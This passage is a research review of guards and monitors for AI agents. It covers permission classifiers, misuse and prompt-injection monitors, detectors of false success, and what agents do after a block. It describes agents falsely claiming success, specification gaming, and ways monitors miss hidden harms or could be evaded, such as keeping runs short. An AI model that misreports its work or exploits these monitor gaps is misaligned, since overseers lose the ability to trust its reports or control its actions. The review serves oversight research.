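| Miss rate | 17% | 81.0% |
| False-block rate | 0.4% | 19.8% |

Most tool calls in ordinary coding don't resemble a violation, so a classifier can approve them easily. Ji and colleagues tested a different mix of actions, leaving out read-only calls and placing permitted and forbidden items side by side. An authorised restart of a production service looks much like an unauthorised one, which makes both false blocks and misses more likely. The classifier also doesn't receive the tool results that might show which items belong to the user.

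Some of the false blocks in the stress test may be blocks that Anthropic intended. One of the prompts describes a stale job that "could use attention". Under the benchmark's rule, this authorises the agent to cancel the matching job, so a block counts as false. Anthropic, however, instructs the classifier to treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not an order. Anthropic also says that auto mode should block the cancellation if an agent asked to "cancel my job" picks the closest match by name.

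Ji and colleagues' miss rate counts every unauthorised change, including the 51 that the classifier never judged. It suits a user who wants to know how much auto mode as a whole will stop. The 70.3% rate, which excludes those 51 changes, is a better measure of the classifier itself, and it is still about four times Anthropic's figure.

A company can't apply either miss rate directly to its own agents. A team whose agents mostly edit and test code in one repository can expect a false-block rate closer to Anthropic's. The stress test results, which describe auto mode as of April 2026, are more worrying for teams that ask agents to clean up shared infrastructure.

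### Commands that hide their effects

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a newer test, examines harm that isn't visible in the command. One example is `make clean && make`, which is meant to remove old build files and compile a program again. The instructions for `clean` are in a file called a Makefile. In one project they delete only the build files, but in another they also delete the source code, so a judge that reads only the command can't tell the two cases apart.

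Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so any block on a twin is a false positive. In auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and the classifier blocked 3.9% of the safe twins. They ran auto mode's classifier on GPT-5.6 Luna and used another company's model as the agent, so these figures reflect auto mode's design more than its performance with Anthropic's models.

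Wu and colleagues' guard, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace with no network access. It then gives a model a short report of which files changed, which credentials the command read, and which connections it attempted. If the model approves, the changes stay. Otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state and tells the agent why. When they replaced auto mode's classifier with this procedure and kept the same agent and judging model, harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9% of dangerous tasks, and false blocks fell from 3.9% to 2.0%.

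In a separate comparison with the standalone version of Caper, the judge made these errors with different information:

| Information given to the judge | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The dialogue and a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The dialogue and the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

A prediction helped the judge catch more harm but left it just as likely to flag harmless tools as suspicious. A report of the command's observed effects gave it a reason to approve those tools. ROC theory would suggest this result, since the report contains new information about what the command does.

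The tasks suit this approach because each harm is visible in a single run. A tool that waits before deleting a file could pass. Caper also can't undo effects outside the isolated copy, such as a message to a remote service. On SABER, an existing benchmark of 682 coding tasks with a wider range of harms, the same replacement reduced harm less, from 14.8% to 10.0%.

### Snowflake's flagged sessions

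Real work contains many harmless actions that resemble attacks. The data company Snowflake built a detector that reads whole agent sessions for cyber misuse, then reviewed 610 internal sessions that the detector had flagged. Reviewers confirmed 21 (3.4%) and classed 561 (92%) as authorised work. Two were candidate detections, and 26 needed more context. Even if all 28 of these were real, only 8% of the flags would have been correct.

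Most of the flagged sessions involved legitimate tasks, such as defensive security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting, that used commands similar to an attacker's. The model's confidence did not reliably indicate which sessions were authorised.

The detector could have had a low false-alarm rate despite this low precision. If the 610 flags had come from 100,000 sessions, the 561 false alarms would be a rate of about 0.6%, close to auto mode's false-block rate. Snowflake doesn't give the total number of sessions, and it warns that the results don't measure accuracy in production. The review also can't provide a miss rate, because it covered only flagged sessions.

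### Judging the conversation or the action

A monitor that reads a whole session can judge whether the conversation contains something harmful or whether the agent is doing something harmful. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) compared these two judgments in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, using about 6,200 conversations that cover two kinds of misuse. In the first, a user splits a harmful goal into requests that look innocent on their own. The second is prompt injection, for which they built cases from AgentDojo runs.

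| Monitor (Gemma 4 26B) | AUC, split-up requests | AUC, prompt injections |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the full history, judges the conversation | 0.960 | 0.521 |
| Reads the full history, judges the agent's current action | 0.952 | 0.985 |
| Reads the current message only, judges the action | 0.904 | 0.921 |

The conversation monitor was barely better than chance on prompt injections because every conversation in that part of the benchmark, harmful or harmless, includes the planted instruction. In the harmful conversations the agent obeys it, and in the harmless ones the agent refuses and finishes the user's task. A monitor that reacts to hostile text will flag both. No threshold brought the conversation monitor's false-alarm rate on injections below 63%, while the action monitor detected 99.7% of the harmful cases with a false-alarm rate of at most 10%.

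With split-up requests, the conversation itself is evidence of the harmful goal, so both monitors did well. The action monitor did only slightly worse than the other, so it is the better choice for an operator who faces both threats. These results come from a synthetic benchmark in which one Gemma model wrote all the agents' messages and simulated the tool results added to the original material. The same approach may work less well against an attacker who tries to evade the monitor.

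Pramod and colleagues also measured when each monitor first raised a flag, counting the flag as timely if it came between the agent's first harmful step and the tool call that completed the harmful goal. On split-up requests, the action monitor detected 94.3% of harmful cases with false alarms limited to 10%, but its first flag was timely in only 43.3% of cases, even at the best threshold for timing. Most of the other flags came too early, often during preparation that caused no direct harm. The 43.3% figure is somewhat optimistic because Pramod and colleagues chose the threshold on the same conversations they used to measure timing.

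An early flag may be welcome if the user is assembling an attack, but the monitors also flagged conversations in which the agent never did anything harmful. Pramod and colleagues rewrote harmful conversations so that the agent refused instead of taking its first harmful step. With most models, monitors that judged the action still flagged 28% to 48% of these refusals. Auto mode avoids this error because it judges only tool calls, and an agent that refuses doesn't make one.

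## Monitors that judge whether the work is correct

Auto mode lets a coding agent finish with broken code as long as the user authorised each step, and a refund cap lets through a refund of the wrong amount if it is within the cap. To catch wrong answers, unfinished tasks and false claims of success, an operator needs a monitor that judges the work itself. Published monitors of this kind miss a large share of failures, and some of their best results come from tests that differ from real use.

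### Why correctness is harder to check than permission

Suppose an agent tells a customer that it has refunded 60 dollars. A gate checks whether the refund is permitted by comparing 60 with the refund cap. A monitor that judges correctness must establish whether the payment system recorded the refund and whether the company owed the customer 60 dollars. It can look up the refund if the operator gives it access to the payment records. But it needs the order, the returns policy and the conversation to work out the right amount, so it has to redo much of the agent's work and can make the same mistakes.

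A benchmark's scorer is given the correct outcome and can read the environment with privileges that a deployed monitor may lack, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out. It therefore can't simply be reused as a runtime guard.

Monitors judge work more accurately when they have access to the true state. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared two ways of scoring 120 runs by agents that operate desktop software. Hand-written code that read each application's state agreed with human reviewers on 113 tasks, while a language model that examined the record of the run agreed on 95. The model had to infer what the record didn't show, such as the parts of a terminal outside a narrow window.

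State checks can fail a task that the agent completed, though. In a case from *Agent World Model* (2026), an agent had to create a routine in an app. The database looked the same before and after, so code that expected a change would have recorded a failure. A judge given both the database evidence and the trajectory correctly marked the task as completed. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a judge helps most when it reads evidence the agent did not use.

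### False claims of success

An airline agent may tell a customer that it has updated a reservation and refunded $686 when the database contains neither change. Advani (2026) calls this *false success* in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* and measures how often it happens in 9,876 τ²-bench runs by models from eight families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

The agents failed 1,730 of these runs. Advani used text patterns to sort the failures by the agent's closing message, and a human reviewer agreed with 91.5% of the labels in a sample of 200. In 616 failures (36%), the agent claimed success. In 753 it admitted that it couldn't finish or handed the customer to a person, and the other 361 were ambiguous. False successes ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason before it answers. Its reasoning tended to contain arguments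 that the action should have worked, but no check of whether it had.

False success made up almost half of the failures in the airline and retail domains, but only 3% in telecom. The simulated telecom customer can check whether the phone works, which may discourage false claims or expose them before the conversation ends. The domains differ in other ways too, and telecom had only 15 such cases, so the cause is uncertain.

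Advani also examined AppWorld, a benchmark in which coding agents use simulated email, payment and music apps and report "success" or "fail" at the end. Agents reported success in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs that ended with a report. These counts exclude agent designs that always report success. The agents used older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.

### Why the judges did badly

Advani asked five language models whether the agent had completed the task, using about 200 τ²-bench runs that were either false or real successes. One prompt left out the closing message, another left out everything the agent wrote, and a third gave the judge a checklist. The best result was an AUC of 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the closing message. The other four judges' best AUCs were between 0.538 and 0.573, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

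Giving the judges more information didn't help. Three of them also received the benchmark's full task specification, including the list of expected actions, and Sonnet's AUC was then 0.632. Advani concludes that the judges had the information they needed and failed to use it.

Confident wording seems to be part of the reason. On a scale from 0 to 1, three judges gave failed runs a failure score 0.27 to 0.36 lower when the agent closed with a confident message than when it admitted the problem. An admission is evidence of failure, but a confident message is little evidence of success when agents write one whether or not the run succeeded.

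These results don't show what a current judge could do. All five judges are older models, and Advani instructed them to return only a verdict and a confidence level, so the three without built-in reasoning could not work through the run before answering. Advani also did not test the most promising combination, which was giving the specification to the two reasoning models.

On AppWorld, the judges received a list of the agent's calls and, in some tests, the task instruction. The best AUC was 0.537. These judges had no access to the apps' data, so the test is weak evidence of how well a judge would do if it could look up the result of the calls.

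### What simple classifiers detect

Advani then trained small text classifiers, which count words and pairs of words and learn which ones are more common in false successes. On τ²-bench, one of them reached an AUC of 0.83 when the training and test data shared no tasks. It took about a millisecond per run, compared with about four seconds for a judge.

The strongest features were phrases such as "has been", "successfully" and "refund of". Removing the 30 strongest features barely changed the result, so the signal isn't confined to a few phrases. A classifier trained on everything except the closing message did nearly as well as one trained on that message alone. But in these two checks the same tasks could appear in both training and testing, so the classifier may have learned which tasks agents usually fail.

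*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) points out that failure predictors in general can score well by recognising hard tasks, but an operator whose agent is already working needs to know whether this particular run is going wrong. Advani's AUC of 0.94 when tasks could appear in both sets suggests that task recognition played some part.

The mix of domains may also have helped. Telecom accounts for 44% of the successful runs but only 2% of the false successes. A classifier that only recognised telecom conversations would therefore have an AUC of about 0.71.

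Classifiers performed worse when the domain changed. Those trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, averaged an AUC of 0.66 to 0.70, because the two domains use different words and tools. Adding 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain raised one type of classifier to 0.83, but another type fell to 0.54. A classifier trained on runs from 2024 and tested on newer runs reached 0.73. Operators can therefore expect to label runs for each new domain, and to do so again as models change their style.

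The AppWorld classifier's AUC of 0.95 measures only how well it separated agents that reported success from agents that admitted failure, because all 1,879 runs in that data set were failures. This is less useful because an operator can already read that in the status report. The classifier relied on patterns such as many calls that read data and few that change it, but Advani did not test whether these patterns distinguish a false success from a real one.

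On τ²-bench, flagging the 10% of runs that the classifier rated most suspicious caught 72% of the false successes. Half of the flags were correct, and about 5% of successful runs were flagged by mistake. Advani recommends using the classifier to choose which runs a person should review, and checking the agent's claims directly against the environment when mistakes have serious consequences.

Advani reports that the best judge caught 13% of false successes at the same 10% flag rate, but this comparison is unfair to the judge. Its precision of 58% implies that nearly half the runs in its test set were false successes, compared with about 7% in the classifier's. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of runs would catch only about a fifth of the false successes there. The AUCs are a better basis for comparison, and the classifier's is still higher.

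### Errors by kind of misbehaviour

A judge's error rates also depend on what is wrong with the work. AutoMonitor-Bench, by Yang and colleagues, tests monitors on answers, code and written reasoning in three categories:

- *Safety and permission violations* include harmful advice and insecure code.
- *Sycophancy and bias* covers cases in which a model abandons a correct answer because the prompt suggests a wrong one.
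- *Specification gaming* means making work look successful without doing what the task intended, for example by hard-coding the output that a test expects.

Each cell below gives the miss rate, then the false-alarm rate, when the monitor answers yes or no without explanation:

| Monitor | Safety and permissions | Sycophancy and bias | Specification gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% / 40% | 24% / 18% | 21% / 55% |
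| DeepSeek-V3 | 1% / 47% | 33% / 21% | 10% / 65% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14% / 52% | 49% / 14% | 38% / 47% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49% / 29% | 29% / 25% | 18% / 50% |

Three of the four monitors missed sycophantic answers most often. A monitor can spot some insecure code by reading it, but it has to solve a maths problem itself to detect a wrong answer. On specification gaming, the monitors flagged about half or more of the benign responses, perhaps because the prompts in that category contain a temptation to cheat whether or not the model cheats.

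Changing the prompt often reduced one type of error but increased the other. When the monitor had to quote evidence, Gemini 2.5 Flash's overall miss rate fell from 15% to 7%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 36% to 58%. Qwen3-14B, however, improved on both, with misses falling from 30% to 20% and false alarms from 39% to 36%. Across all 22 monitors, those with fewer misses tended to have more false alarms (correlation of −0.54).

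Training a monitor helped mainly with the kind of misbehaviour in the training data. Yang and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model to recognise insecure code, and its miss rate on such code fell from 59% to zero, with 3% false alarms. The same model missed 86% of specification gaming in code, compared with 49% for the untrained model. Training on their full data set still resulted in a 70% miss rate on specification gaming.

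All four monitors in the table are older models. Older models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, also wrote the sycophancy and specification gaming responses. Current monitors may do better, but current agents may produce flaws that are harder to notice.

### CURA: an alarm based on behaviour

A monitor can also look for signs of trouble while the agent works, without deciding whether the result is right. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tested this on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting. The agent, built on the 2026 model Qwen3.7-plus, fully solved 290 of 361 tasks. Of the 71 failures, 64 ended with a claim of success and none with an admission of failure.

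The agent's instructions partly explain this. They reserved the failure option for unrecoverable errors and told the agent not to question an earlier check that had found the task feasible. In four runs, the agent correctly concluded in its reasoning that the task was impossible, then deferred to that check. Some of the 71 tasks earned partial credit, so not every false claim followed a complete failure.

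Models also predict their own failures too late for the predictions to be much use. In *BAGEN* (2026), after using 60% of their budget, models in failing runs still predicted more than 70% of the time that they could finish.

CURA combines six signals at each step. They include how much text the agent produces, whether it keeps returning to the same screens, whether the next screen is unusual compared with successful runs, and whether its reasoning contains phrases such as "going in circles" or "try again". The monitor puts the signals on a common scale and adds them up to get a step score *S*, which is higher when the step looks riskier. It then updates a running total *W*:

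*W* at this step = max(0, *W* at the previous step + *S* − 0.5)

Suppose the first four step scores are 0.2, 1.5, 2.0 and −1.0. The running total after each step is 0, 1.0, 2.5 and 1.0. One odd step has little lasting effect, but a long run of high scores pushes the total over the threshold and raises the alarm.

Kumar and colleagues set the threshold using successful runs that they had not used to build the signals. They lowered it step by step and stopped when a statistical test could no longer confirm that false alarms were within the chosen limit. With a limit of 10%, this procedure has at least a 95% chance of choosing a threshold whose true false-alarm rate is 10% or less, if future successful runs resemble the earlier ones. CURA's calibration guarantees nothing about misses because it uses only known successes, unlike Ray's, which used known violations to limit them.

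| False-alarm limit | Successful runs flagged | Failures detected | Median steps between alarm and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 |

Kumar and colleagues repeatedly tested the 10% setting on successful runs not used for fitting or calibration. The monitor detected 41% of failures with 5.6% false alarms, and its warnings usually came early enough for someone to act. About 30 of its 49 alarms were correct, which partly reflects the agent's 20% failure rate. If the agent failed in only 5% of tasks, about three in four alarms would be false.

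Much of the signal comes from the length of the run. At the 10% limit, an alarm based only on the amount of text the agent produced detected 34% of failures, as did one based on the number of steps. CURA detected about five more of the 71 failures, but at the 5% limit the text-length alarm did slightly better than CURA. CURA's lead was wider at the 20% limit, where it detected 56% of failures in the held-out test, compared with 38% for text length and 47% for steps.

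CURA works best when an agent struggles for a long time. At the 10% limit, it detected 17 of 28 failures in tasks that used several applications, but only 2 of 9 in the browser and none of the 5 in the document editor and media player. The failures it missed were typically short runs with little repetition that ended in a confident wrong claim.

The monitor also can't detect a mistaken belief. In one document task, the agent smoothly carried out a plan based on wrong assumptions about style and would have scored 0.29 out of 1. The same agent scored 0.99 with the right content, and nothing in its behaviour distinguished the two runs.

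The threshold doesn't carry over to a different agent. When a stronger model wrote the plans, the false-alarm rate tripled. On a much weaker agent, adding CURA's signals to run length gave no improvement. Each new agent therefore needs its own set of successful runs, and someone has to confirm that those runs succeeded. Kumar and colleagues also warn that an agent trying to avoid detection could keep its runs short and leave out the telltale phrases.

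### Why abstention needs a random comparison

Some monitors abstain, meaning they withhold an answer that looks suspicious. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested such a monitor on agents that answered questions using simulated weather, calendar, medical and retail tools. The monitor abstained in two cases: when a run produced a second tool error, or when the answer contained a number that appeared in no tool result.

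With GPT-4o-mini, the monitor abstained on a third of 600 tasks, and the share of tasks answered wrongly fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. Withholding a third of the answers at random would have lowered that share to about 37%, which accounts for most of the drop. Any abstention reduces both wrong and right answers, so a monitor must beat random abstention at equal coverage (the same share of tasks answered) to show that it recognises errors.

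| Model | Tasks on which the monitor abstained | Wrong answers, no monitor | Wrong answers, monitor | Wrong answers, random abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.5% | 55.8% | 32.8% | 37.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.3% | 55.3% | 31.3% | 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.0% | 45.0% | 37.0% | 32.9% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 13.3% | 43.0% | 39.0% | 37.3% |

For GPT-4o-mini, only about 4 of the 23 points come from choosing the right answers to withhold. For the other three models, the monitor's figures were slightly worse than chance. CURA did better than chance. At the 10% limit, it flagged 14% of all runs and caught 42% of the failures, while flagging the same share at random would have caught about 14%.

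With GPT-4o-mini, 85% of the answers withheld after repeated tool errors would have been wrong, compared with 24% of those withheld for an unsupported number. The rule against unsupported numbers wrongly flagged list numbering and parts of dates. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) also requires every figure an agent states to match a tool result. The idea is sound, but the monitor has to distinguish numbers that are claims from those that are not.

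Even the small gain for GPT-4o-mini is doubtful, because it was measured with a crude text match that could count an answer as correct if it shared one word with a reference such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai". Gurram later rescored the runs with code that recomputed the right tool results and checked the calls, the final state and the values in the answer. The monitor had abstained on 186 of the 475 tasks this code could check. The unmonitored agent had been wrong on 100 of those 186, fewer than the 130 expected if the monitor had abstained at random. Across all 475 tasks, correct answers fell from 144 without the monitor to 41 with it. Some of this drop is variation between runs, but Gurram withdrew the earlier claim that the monitor reduces hallucination. The study tested only older models.

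The monitor also missed a common way for an answer to go wrong. Gurram replaced one argument in the agent's first call with a valid but wrong value, such as Manchester for London. When the altered call ran without errors, the agent failed two thirds of the tasks it would otherwise have solved. The tool-error rule fired no more often than usual, because the tool worked normally and returned the weather for the wrong city. The number rule can't help if the agent correctly copies the temperature from that result. Comparing the city in the call with the city in the user's request would catch this error, but the check would need another way to identify the intended city when the user doesn't name it.

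## What happens to the task after a block

When a guard blocks a refund, the customer's task is still unfinished. The agent may correct the amount, ask the customer a question, propose the same refund again, try another tool or give up. A run recorded without a guard contains none of these reactions, so an operator can't use error rates measured on such recordings to predict how many tasks the guarded agent will complete. A block can also raise task success, as the airline checks did by keeping wrong entries out of the database.

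### Five ways to respond

Suppose an agent proposes to refund an order to a gift card, but the policy allows refunds only to the original payment method. The guard can respond in several ways:

- A *bare refusal* tells the agent only that the call did not run.
- A *refusal with a reason* also names the rule that the call broke.
- An *automatic repair* changes the gift card to the original payment method and submits the corrected call.
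- *Escalation* pauses the call until a person approves or rejects it.
- *Stopping the task* ends the agent's work, and the customer has to start again or wait for an employee.

The harm from a false block depends on what happens after it. The agent may lose only a single step if it can correct the problem and try again, but the customer loses the whole task if the guard stops it.

### Two agents that look the same until a guard blocks them

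Ray gives an example of why recordings are not enough. Two agents each make two proposals per task. The same judge scores both agents, and it is useless because it gives every proposal the same score. The first proposal is sometimes a violation. If the guard allows the first proposal, both agents always make an acceptable second one. Recordings of the two agents without a guard are therefore identical.

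The two agents differ only in what they do after a block. The first does nothing harmful, while the second may propose a new violation. An operator who tolerates no violations has to block every first proposal, because the scores don't help in choosing which ones to block. The guard can then allow whatever the first agent does next, but it has to block the second agent again.

Suppose 20% of first proposals are violations, and half of the second agent's proposals after a block are violations too. The guard then blocks an average of 0.8 acceptable proposals per task with the first agent and 1.3 with the second. The operator cannot determine which agent they have from the unguarded recordings and the judge's scores, and has to run the agent with the guard in place to find out.

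In another of Ray's constructed examples, the judge is useful, but the agent tries again after a block. The judge gives 40% of first proposals a high score, and 80% of those are violations, compared with 20% of the low-scoring ones. Retries always score low, but 60% of them are violations when the blocked proposal scored high, compared with 2% when the blocked proposal scored low.

The numbers here are invented, though real agents do retry after a block. A guard that blocks only high scores would let a violation through in 12% of tasks if each block ended the task, but in 36% if the agent can retry. A guard that keeps a record of what it blocked can apply stricter thresholds to retries that follow a high score. To keep violations to 5% of tasks, such a guard makes about 0.55 false blocks per task, compared with 1.14 for a guard that applies the same thresholds at every step.

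### Reruns with a working agent

Ray then ran a small agent, Qwen2.5-7B, on AgentDojo with a gate that dropped any call whose score reached a threshold. Each condition had 949 episodes, all containing an attack:

| Judge | Calls stopped | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, threshold 0.7 | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, threshold 0.5 | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% |

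The gate with the 3B judge prevented most attacks, but it did so by stopping most of what the agent tried to do. The gate with the 7B judge had little effect on task success, and its effect on attacks was not statistically significant. The two gates used different thresholds, so the table doesn't show which judge is better.

The clearest loss was in the office workspace, where the stricter gate stopped 85% of calls and cut task success from 26.4% to 16.3%, although no attack succeeded there even without a gate. In banking, it stopped 91% of calls, but task success hardly changed (38.2% without the gate and 37.5% with it), so the share of calls stopped is a poor guide to the share of tasks lost.

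Gemma-2-9B, the reference judge in the 23-judge test, did no better in this setting. At its strictest threshold in banking, it stopped 35% of calls and lowered task success from 41% to 33%, but successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9 out of 144.

Ray also reran 389 pairs of user tasks and attacks with and without each gate. With the 3B judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it. With the 7B judge, 29 succeeded only without the gate and 22 only with it. Ray concludes that a block can redirect the agent into an attack it would otherwise have avoided.

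Some of these new attacks are probably due to chance, though. When Ray repeated the unguarded condition on the same three environments, successful attacks fell from 45 to 38. The 7B judge stopped no calls in the travel environment, yet successful attacks there rose from 8 to 9. A fairer test would compare each gate with a second unguarded run, to see how many new attacks appear without any block.

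### Telling the agent which rule it broke

In *LeanGuard*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested whether an explanation helps. Their violation gate has 45 rules for τ²-bench, written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. A proof shows that the gate applies the rules as written, but people still had to check that the rules match the policy.

Five Qwen models attempted 278 tasks once under each of three conditions. In the first, the agent had no guard. In the second, when the guard blocked a call, the agent received only a notice that the call had not run. In the third, the notice also included the violated rule and a hint, such as "ask the customer to confirm the exchange".

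| Model | No guard | Bare refusal | Refusal with reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 48.9% | 41.4% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 68.3% | 66.9% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 83.8% | 79.5% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.9% | 80.9% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.7% | 75.9% | 71.2% |
| All | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

No call that the gate denied was executed. Task success fell when the gate refused calls without giving a reason, and the drop is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). The drop was smaller when the gate gave reasons, and it could be due to chance (p = 0.21). The two-point advantage of giving reasons over not giving them could also be due to chance (p = 0.13).

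The evidence that reasons change the agent's next step is stronger. Agents repeated the same call and were denied again after 30% of denials without a reason, compared with 22% of denials with one. An agent recovered a denied action if it met the missing requirement and then carried out the action. Agents recovered 48 of 526 denied actions (9.1%) with reasons and 34 of 620 (5.5%) without. In both conditions, about three quarters of the recovered actions were in tasks that the agent went on to solve.

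A recovery rate of 9% sounds low, but many denied calls had nothing to recover. Sankar and colleagues sorted the 1,613 policy denials by what would have fixed them:

| Fix | Denials |
|---|---|
| Use another tool from the agent's own set | 534 |
| Take an earlier step first, such as identifying the customer | 298 |
| Change the arguments | 252 |
| Get the customer's approval | 185 |
| None, because the agent had already done it | 191 |
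| None, because the policy forbids it | 153 |

The gate also had few harmful changes to prevent. Without it, agents made 33 known forbidden changes to the data, in 28 of 1,390 runs. The true number may be higher because the replay that found them couldn't check whether the customer had agreed. Most calls that broke a rule changed nothing, so blocking them could do little to improve the final result.

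The overall loss came from the retail tasks, where success fell by 7.9 points even when denials came with reasons. Success rose by 2.4 points in airline and 2.5 in telecom. A repeat with Qwen3.5-4B, with four runs per task on the benchmark's official test set, also found a loss in retail (11.9 points) and a gain in telecom (3.1 points). Some of the retail loss may come from the gate's rules. One rule, which denied 158 calls, set a stricter limit than the benchmark's policy on how often an agent could modify an order.

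The explanations probably did not cause the drop for Qwen3.8-27B. The model solved 43 tasks with bare refusals that it failed with reasons, but in 35 of those it never received a denial in the run with reasons, so it saw no explanation. The simulated customer or the agent had behaved differently between the two runs. Each task was run only once per condition, so the same variation affects the gains in the table.

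The reason for a block is useful only if the agent can act on it. Sankar and colleagues also tested the gate on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, where they let the agents read data but gave them no way to get permission to change it. With the gate, the success rate of direct prompt injections fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. Telecom was the exception. Its harmless tasks rarely require changing data, so their success rate stayed at about 75%, while that of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

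### Repairing the call automatically

Sankar and colleagues also wrote a program that looks for a permitted version of a denied call without asking a model. It works in three steps:

1. It lists up to 32 small edits to the call, in order of preference. A separate condition defines which edits preserve what the user wanted.
2. It tries to prove, for each edit in turn, that the policy allows the edited call.
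3. It returns the first edit for which it finds a proof. The edited call must still pass through the gate, because the data may have changed in the meantime.

For example, if an account has 40 units left of a 100-unit budget and the agent proposes to spend 70, the program can reduce the amount to 40, provided the task allows a smaller purchase.

The program found a repair for 88 of the 252 denials that different arguments could fix, usually within a few milliseconds. Of these repairs, 64 sent a refund to the original payment method and 18 paid for a flight change by card instead of with a travel certificate. The repairs cover only about 5% of all denials, since new arguments can't supply a missing approval or earlier step.

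Proving that the policy allows a call doesn't show that the customer wants it. A customer who asked for a gift card refund might prefer to keep the item if the money has to go back to an old card. How well the repair preserves the user's intent depends on the condition that decides which edits are acceptable, and someone has to write that condition.

The effect on task success is unknown because the program ran on recorded denials and no agent received a repair. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later made the same edit itself, and 16 of those tasks succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. This suggests that many repairs were right, but an agent that finds the right edit may also be doing better on the rest of the task.

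Similarly, in Ray's theory, replacing a call can reduce the loss from false blocks if the replacement is safe and preserves more of the task's value than a block would. Replacing calls doesn't let the gate enforce any new kind of policy.

### A limited number of second tries

*Think Before You Act* (2026) tests a gate called JevAct that sends suspicious proposals back for revision. The gate checks tool calls that change data and, in telecom, attempts to transfer the customer to a person or declare that nothing more can be done. Code checks facts in the tool records, and a decision model answers yes-or-no questions about the conversation.

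If a check fails, the agent gets the reason and writes a new proposal. The system then deletes the rejected proposal and the feedback so that old criticism doesn't fill up the conversation. The agent gets at most two revisions for a data change and one for a hand-off. After that, its next proposal goes through without a check. This limit keeps the agent from getting stuck in a loop, but it also lets an agent carry out a forbidden change if it keeps proposing it.

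The gains were largest on the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, where agents often give up too early. All eight agents improved, and the share of tasks they solved in all three runs rose by an average of 16.9 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 39.5% to 80.7%. On the airline tasks, four of six agents improved on this measure and two got worse.

The telecom result may depend on which model simulates the customer. The main test used GPT-4.1. With gpt-oss-120b instead, the gain disappeared (a change of −1.8 points, with an interval from −7.9 to 4.4).

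A gate like this may help partly because it gives the agent a second try, whether or not it has found a real problem. To test this, the researchers compared JevAct with a gate that sent back every data change once, right or wrong. With GPT-4.1 as the agent on the airline tasks, the share solved in all three runs was 26% without a gate, 28% with the gate that sent everything back and 40% with JevAct. With gpt-oss-120b, the share rose from 32% to 42% whether changes were sent back by JevAct, every time or at random, so the test gives no evidence that the gate's judgement mattered for that agent.

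False alarms can do little harm when the agent only has to try once more. On 609 recorded telecom hand-offs, the check flagged 319 of the 533 fixes the tasks still needed, but also 193 of the 245 they didn't need. An unneeded fix takes some of the customer's time, and the agent can then hand over as planned. In the airline tasks, the same kind of check would have interrupted 26% of the hand-offs in tasks the agent had solved, so the researchers switched it off there.

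The study also found that task results differed widely between two judges that made nearly the same decisions in a replay. On the same 609 hand-offs, a smaller version of the decision model matched the standard one 97% of the time and was no more accurate. In live telecom runs, however, all four agents tested did better with the smaller version, which the replay would not have predicted. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 94.7% of tasks in all three runs with it, compared with 68.4% with the standard version. The replay covered only hand-offs, so the difference could come from the checks on data changes or from variation between runs.

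Feedback also can't correct an error that the gate doesn't detect. Of 101 incorrect data changes that the researchers labelled during development, 42 passed all of the gate's questions, because the questions covered the policy but not what the customer had asked for.

### Passing the decision to a person

Escalating a false block to a person could allow the task to continue, if the person answers in time and decides correctly. Sankar and colleagues required the customer to confirm certain changes, but a language model simulated the confirmation screen and sometimes produced incorrect approvals. They did not measure how many tasks succeed when a real person decides.

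A real reviewer also misses some violations and blocks some acceptable actions, as the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' approval experiment did. The agent has to wait for the reviewer's answer, and a customer may leave before it arrives.

### Stopping the task

When a block ends the task, the false-block rate predicts task success fairly well. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* measured both on 300 safe household tasks in a simulator, with GPT-4o planning the robot's actions. Without a guard, the robot completed 64.8% of them. If every interruption ended the task, and interrupted tasks were no harder than the others, a guard that interrupted 20% of tasks would leave 80% of that figure, or 51.8%. The last column applies this calculation to six of the guards tested:

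| Guard | Safe tasks interrupted | Tasks completed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | 3.4% | 63.8% | 62.6% |
| Llama Guard, reads plan and image | 11.7% | 57.9% | 57.2% |
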